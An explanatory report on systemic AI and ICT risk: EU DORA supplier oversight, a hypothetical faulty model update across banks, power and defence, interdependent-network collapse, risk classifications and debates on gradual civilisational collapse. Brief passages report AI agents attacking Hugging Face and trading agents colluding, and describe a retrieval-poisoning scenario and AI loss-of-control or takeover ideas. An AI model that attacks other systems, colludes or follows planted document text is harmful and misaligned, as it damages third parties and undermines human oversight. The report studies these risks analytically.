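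Firms must also test their systems, and the most important firms undergo "threat-led penetration testing", in which specialists imitate real attackers. Suppliers that support a critical function may have to take part. These tests are good at finding ways to break in, but they are unlikely to reveal mistakes in future updates.

DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. In ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities explain that they used the registers to find candidates. They then judged how much financial firms relied on each one and how easily another could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, which ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names:

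| Main business | Designated companies |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud computing and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

The list includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI models, but no company that mainly does so, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In December 2026 Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party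 providers* notes that companies can also volunteer. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare are not on the list either, despite the outages they caused.

Designation does not prevent outages. CNA reports that a Google Cloud failure affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026 and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. These outages show how much firms depend on shared suppliers, but they are not evidence that AI is unreliable.

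One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. PayTechLaw puts the staff at about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two per provider. The authorities can demand information, inspect premises and fine a provider that refuses to cooperate, but they can only recommend changes to how it runs its services. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the authorities could still have limited control over cloud companies. Several providers on the list are European subsidiaries of American groups, and the engineers who could make a change may work for the parent company.

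As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or stop using a provider. This power is hard to use when the provider is critical, because forcing ten banks to leave it at once could do as much damage as an outage.

In July 2026 the three authorities also set out how they expect firms to manage the risks of frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement puts no new duties on AI developers, so banks have to secure audits, incident warnings and exit rights through their contracts. Small banks have little power to bargain with large developers for these terms.

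The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", also in force since January 2025, but there the Treasury decides which companies to designate. A designated company must itself report serious incidents to the financial regulators and the affected customers, whereas DORA makes the banks report. If the Treasury had already designated the company where an incident began, the regulators would get one report from that company instead of several partial ones from banks. They can also order a designated company to act. Like DORA, the British regime covers services to finance but not to power companies or armed forces.

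### One faulty update under both laws

Suppose an AI developer not designated under DORA releases an update on the morning of 3 December 2026. The update makes the developer's model read dates in American order, so it reads 3/12 as 12 March.

Ten banks use the model to screen payments for fraud. It treats that day's payments as almost nine months old and blocks many of them. A power company uses the model to forecast demand. It predicts demand for a mild spring evening, so the company buys too little electricity and some districts lose power for three hours. A defence ministry uses the model to schedule fuel deliveries, and it cancels several that look long overdue.

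These are common-cause failures, but they could set off cascades. Shops without power can't take card payments, and a fuel supplier whose bank has blocked its transfers can't pay the drivers who serve the ministry.

| Organisation | What it must report | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | Major incidents, under DORA | National financial supervisors, who inform the EU authorities |
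| Developer | Serious incidents, under the AI Act | The AI Office |
| Power company | Significant incidents, under NIS2, a separate EU cybersecurity law | The national cybersecurity authority |
| Defence ministry | Nothing under these laws | Its own chain of command |

The developer might not have to report a three-hour power cut. Under the AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", so the power cut may not qualify unless it also kills or badly injures someone or seriously damages property. If it does qualify as an irreversible disruption, the Code gives the developer two days to make its first report.

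The financial supervisors would probably know the most. Within a day they could receive ten reports naming the same supplier. But they would not automatically learn about the power company or the ministry, and they might blame the power cut for payments that failed in the evening. The AI Office would know about the model but not which banks relied on it, because the registers that show this go to the financial supervisors.

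The developer could end the failure fastest by restoring the previous version. The AI Office can demand information and, in serious cases, make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but this would probably take longer than the failure lasted. Financial supervisors could give orders to the banks but not to the developer. Neither law has an equivalent of the automatic trading halt that helped end the flash crash. A bank that noticed the fault could switch the model off, but it would then have to check payments by hand or accept more fraud.

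A warning from the developer to every customer would be more useful that day than any of these reports. The banks might get one, because DORA requires their contracts to include incident notification. Whether the ministry got one would depend on its own contract.

The postponed high-risk rules would change little here even after December 2027. They exempt fraud detection and military systems, and they would cover the power company's forecasting tool only if it counted as a safety component.

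### Cost and the risk of conformity

Some critics argue that more rules would raise costs and push firms towards the same few approved suppliers. If compliance costs €5 million a year, a developer with 1,000 customers can recover it by charging each €5,000, while a rival with 20 customers would have to charge each €250,000. The EU has conceded part of this argument in the Omnibus, which says the AI Act's compliance burden was heavier than expected. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a related concern that large companies could gain more influence over how the rules work because regulators depend on their expertise and infrastructure.

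Rules can also make firms act at the same time. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested in December that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, CNA reports. A short deadline would give attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but it would make it harder for one bank to try an update before the others install it.

The objection is weaker against the AI Act's duties for advanced models, because most small developers' models fall below the computing threshold. Hacker and colleagues accept that sparing small developers is a legitimate reason to limit who has to comply, but they disagree with treating smaller models as incapable of causing systemic risk. The objection is stronger against DORA, because a bank must make similar contractual demands of small and large suppliers that support a critical function.

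DORA requires banks to consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier and to plan how they would leave it, but each bank looks mainly at its own position. Ten banks could each have two suppliers and still all depend on the same two. Only someone who compares the banks' registers can notice this. Compiling a register costs a bank about the same whichever suppliers it chooses. Supervisors could therefore use the registers to discourage banks from all relying on the same suppliers, without approving any particular product.

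In 2027 the Commission will ask the supervisory authorities for advice on DORA's scope and on its criteria for designating critical providers. This would be a chance to make the registers show which AI model each service uses, but the registers would still not cover power companies or defence ministries.

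## How researchers study failures that spread between systems

DORA's registers cover only the financial sector. Researchers have used mathematical models, classifications of risk, reviews of published evidence and invented scenarios to study how failures cross from one sector to another. These methods establish different things. For example, a model can show that a certain kind of collapse is possible without showing that any real power grid is close to it.

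### Two networks that need each other

The best-known mathematical result comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in Nature in 2010), which does not involve AI. The paper models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station powers one computer, which controls that station. A station works only if its computer works and it is still connected to the main body of the power network. Likewise, a computer works only if its station works and it is still connected to the main body of the computer network.

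Suppose a storm knocks out some power stations. Their computers lose power, which cuts other computers off from the main communication network. The stations that those computers control then stop, which breaks up the power network further. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until no more stations or computers fail, or none are left.

Let p be the share of stations that survive the storm, k the average number of links that each station or computer has within its own network, and S the share still working at the end. If the links are random, a single network that depends on nothing else ends up with

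S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

The part in brackets is the chance that a station has at least one link to the part of the network that still works. When two networks depend on each other, a station and its computer must each have such a link, so the equation becomes

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square makes the collapse abrupt. If each node (a station or a computer) has four links on average and only 1% of the nodes still work, a node has about a 4% chance of a link to the working part in one network, but only about a 0.15% chance of having one in both. A working part that small can stay connected in a single network but not in two dependent ones, so in dependent networks the working part drops to zero without passing through the small sizes.

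With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, two dependent networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network collapses when it loses 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of its nodes, while the dependent pair collapses at 1 − 2.4554/4, or about 39%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a later review, calls the second kind of collapse a hybrid because the share of nodes still working falls more and more steeply and then drops abruptly to zero.

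The collapse may also come late. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows simulations of networks with 128,000 nodes, just past the threshold for collapse, in which the share of nodes still working levelled off for many rounds of failures before it fell to zero. An operator who saw the losses slow could easily think the worst was over.

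Networks that depend less on each other collapse gradually rather than abruptly. Havlin and colleagues describe a case in which some nodes can work without the other network, like a server with its own emergency power supply. The collapse was abrupt when 80% of the nodes depended on the other network. When 10% did, the share of nodes still working shrank smoothly, and the networks could lose more nodes before they failed. Backup power therefore limits the damage and gives people some warning.

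A single network with a few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, withstands random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that, in their model, hubs make two networks that depend on each other more fragile, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other. A huge data centre that gets its power from one remote substation would be an example.

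### How well the model fits real infrastructure

Havlin and colleagues illustrate the theory with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. Their map puts the power stations and communication servers in their real locations, but the researchers assumed that each server was linked to the nearest power station. The map shows how a failure could have moved back and forth between the networks, but it isn't evidence that this happened. European grid operators investigated the blackout and traced it to two heavily loaded lines in Switzerland that had sagged too close to trees. The remaining lines into Italy then disconnected one after another, which can be explained without a failing computer network.

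Some systems do depend on each other. During the Texas storm of 2021, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to the power stations. But mutual dependence may be less common than the theory suggests. In 2008, Eric Luiijf and colleagues analysed a database of infrastructure failures reported in the news. They found that only a few sectors started most of the cascades in Europe, and that hardly any reports described failures that spread to another sector and back. Journalists may miss such effects, though, because a blackout's return effect on the grid is harder to see than the blackout itself.

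The model also leaves out how links between systems can help stop failures as well as spread them. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues replaced the simple power network with one that followed the physics of electricity, and let the communication network help operators control the grid during a failure. In most of their tests, closer coupling then made the system safer, the opposite of what the simple model predicts.

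The model also has a gap in how it treats backups. In the model, a node with its own backup always helps, but Virginia's data centres disturbed the grid by switching to theirs. The 39% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to any real grid. The theory does establish that when two systems depend heavily on each other, a long record of small, contained failures is poor evidence of safety, because the systems may collapse without warning.

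### What counts as systemic

Network theory doesn't determine which AI failures are worth modelling. Several groups have tried to classify these failures, but they disagree about what makes a risk systemic. One possible failure is a faulty update that makes an AI model shared by ten banks reject legitimate payments.

Hacker and colleagues would place this case at the first of their four levels, where a single model used by many organisations fails. At the second level, several models fail together, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar data. The third covers models built into large online platforms, as when the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people on X without their consent. The fourth covers models built into institutions, for example when police forces use software trained on biased records to decide where to patrol.

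Hacker and colleagues also offer four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms, whether it might be irreversible, and whether the system is complex enough for harm to spread unpredictably. The faulty update scores high on scale and low on irreversibility, since the developer can withdraw it. All four criteria are matters of degree, so two careful assessors could disagree about this case. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier work on this difficulty by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, which found that computer scientists, lawyers and engineers can model systemic risk in legitimate but incompatible ways.

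*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines harms that emerge when AI agents interact and that nobody could deduce from one agent's behaviour alone. It defines a harm as systemic if it could affect a large part of society, whether suddenly, like a blackout, or slowly, like growing political polarisation. In one of its two hypothetical scenarios, AI agents trade electricity on a local grid. They may all buy or sell at once, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In the other, agents in a welfare system gradually start to score people, though nobody designed them to.

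The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published a broader report in 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In it, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but get in each other's way, and conflict happens when their goals clash. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as among the trading programs that learned to hold back their orders. The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including selection pressures and the network effects that let a small change spread. It includes failures that do little harm, so two delivery robots blocking each other in a corridor would count. Darius and colleagues consider this report the closest to their own study but say they focus more on consequences for whole systems.

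Grey and Segerie (2025) give more weight to intention in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. They call a risk systemic if it arises from AI's integration into society and no single actor intended it. The faulty update could qualify if it set off a cascade. But if criminals used AI to disable the same ten banks, this would count as misuse, however far the damage spread. The distinction helps in deciding whom to punish or retrain, but it is much less useful to a bank supervisor, who must deal with ten closed banks in either case.

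In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) distinguish AI's direct environmental effects, such as its electricity use, from systemic ones, which they acknowledge are hard to quantify. One systemic effect would be AI making oil cheaper to extract, so that people burn more of it.

A bank could not use any of these classifications to estimate how likely a failure is, but some of them suggest experiments. Hammond and colleagues' scheme is the easiest to test, because researchers can change agents' incentives and check whether the type of failure changes as expected. Researchers could also test the electricity scenario by running the same simulated market once with copies of a single model and once with several different models. If prices swung just as widely both times, the shared model would not be the cause.

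### What the literature on AI and infrastructure contains

In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, looked for evidence on how frontier AI affects the security of critical infrastructure. They kept 226 sources, most published between 2015 and January 2026, and sorted them under five headings, allowing a source to count under more than one.

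| Subject | Sources |
| --- | --- |
| New abilities for attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Ways into a system through data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Loss of effective human control | 40 |
| Organisations' ability to respond | 35 |
| Spread from one system to another | 23 |

Only about a tenth of the sources therefore deal with the spread of failures between systems, and Thapa and colleagues call this evidence "comparatively sparse". The counts measure how much has been written about each topic, not how often failures happen. The search also covered work on security and excluded accidents unless they were relevant to security, which probably favoured papers about attackers. The gap is still plausible, because researchers can quickly test in a laboratory whether a model finds software flaws, but they cannot cut off a city's power to study the effect on its banks.

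In the review's example of how a failure might spread, an electricity company uses an AI assistant that looks up manuals and maintenance notes. An attacker alters one of these documents, so the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible way to reroute power. A rushed operator follows the recommendation. The change strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other software reuses the same false information, which makes the fault harder to find.

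Each step is plausible, but the example is hypothetical. The review overstates the contrast between physical failures, which it describes as spreading over hours, and AI failures, which it says could spread at machine speed. The data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid within seconds without any AI failure, and the flash crash needed only simple programs. AI could still make fast failures more common by automating decisions that people now make slowly.

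In their review, Thapa and colleagues suggest that operators measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until somebody has contained it, including the time people spend checking the alarm and getting permission to act. Most AI security research measures how accurately detectors work, which is little help in estimating this time. Some of the incidents already described allow a rough comparison. Cloudflare took almost three and a half hours to replace its bad file. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face about nine days after the attack began. If companies published such times routinely, researchers would have better evidence and could compare the times with how fast failures spread.

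### Putting a price on something that has never happened

Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, which doesn't work for disasters that have never happened. Suppose an AI failure that costs $100 billion has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who relies on history has a 95% chance of seeing no such failure in the first ten years, and would then put the loss at zero. If the failure instead happens in the third year, the analyst's estimate jumps to $33 billion a year.

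*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using two separate teams to study possible catastrophes. One team invents detailed scenarios. The other, made up of underwriters, the people who set prices for insurers, estimates the probability and cost of each one. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the process as they learn more. Keeping the teams apart matters because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may overestimate how likely it is.

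American law already requires something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government had insurers calculate what they would owe for damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the area of contamination. An equally detailed AI scenario would have to specify which model failed, which companies used it and how long they took to switch, and much of that information is secret.

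In the simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' model, the total loss over a period is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the cost of one. The model treats these costs as independent of each other. For cascades this is a serious weakness, because one failure makes the next more likely. Underwriters could treat a whole cascade as a single catastrophe and estimate its total cost, but to do that they would need to know how far it would spread.

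Estimates of the damage from such failures can be very uncertain. In 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, put the worldwide cost of a major cyberattack on a payments system at $3.5 trillion over five years. Its figures ranged from $2.2 trillion for the mildest version to $16 trillion for the most severe, and the scenario did not involve AI. Such estimates can help an insurer or a government decide how much money to hold in reserve, but they are not measurements, and several underwriters may reach the same figure only because they made the same assumptions.

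### Could accumulated disruptions end in collapse?

Researchers disagree most about the worst case. Many who worry that AI could end civilisation picture a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a machine far more intelligent than people. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-developed the four-level classification, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, could instead gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in each other. A modest shock could then set off failures that reinforce each other until society collapses permanently.

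Her best argument is that the harms interact. People usually assess them one at a time, and each may look survivable. But a country whose citizens no longer trust official announcements would find it harder to stop a bank run, and a country with a weakened banking system would find it harder to pay for repairs after a cyberattack. The coupled networks behave similarly, since the pair that had lost 38% of its nodes still partly worked, but losing another 1% destroyed it. Danielsson also supports her argument with his point that the state of the system matters more in a financial crisis than the size of the shock.

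Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of capacity to absorb shocks, and AI-related disruptions remove 10 units a year. If people restore only 8 units a year, capacity falls to 20 after 40 years, and the society can no longer absorb a shock of 25. If they restore all 10, the same disruptions can continue indefinitely without bringing collapse any closer. To make her case, Kasirzadeh would need to show that repair is falling behind. She also does not say where the critical thresholds lie, but suggests that researchers could look for them using historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring.

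*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) breaks the route from an AI-related hazard to permanent catastrophe into steps. The hazard must have real effects, the effects must spread widely, attempts to stop them must fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation must follow, and people must then be unable to recover. Any argument that AI could cause such a catastrophe needs separate evidence for each step. Proof that an AI failure can close banks in ten countries supports the early steps but is almost no evidence for the last one.

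Their argument is most persuasive at the last step. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Survivors would only have to rebuild enough to give humanity a worthwhile future, not the same banks or governments. A society that has not recovered after 50 years might still recover after 100, so even a very long collapse is not necessarily permanent. Grey and Segerie likewise cite a 2020 analysis that found a collapse with no recovery was possible but extremely unlikely.

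Sienicki and Sienicki express the point as a formula. The chance of a permanent loss that comes through a catastrophe is

p × (1 − Q)

where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss once it has happened. If p is 2% and Q is 99%, the result is 0.02%. If Q is only 90%, it is 0.2%, ten times as high. They give no estimates of their own for either number.

Kasirzadeh's argument gives a reason to expect p and Q to get worse together. The institutions that could prevent a catastrophe, such as working governments and trusted sources of information, are often those people would need to recover from it. If AI weakens them, p rises and Q falls. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this, noting that prevention and recovery may rely on the same institutions. How far Q could fall remains in dispute, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not include an estimate.

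The two positions are also closer on the gradual, permanent loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could lose control of their future without any disaster, by handing more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. But they again want evidence that the loss would be permanent, because people often delegate decisions and later change their minds.

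Proof of every step towards a permanent collapse would come too late to prevent it. But researchers can already measure some of the earlier steps. They could track how long similar outages take to repair, and whether damage from one disruption remains when the next arrives. Steadily slower recoveries would support the idea that harms are accumulating. They would not show that the harms lead to permanent collapse, because society would still be recovering from each disruption.
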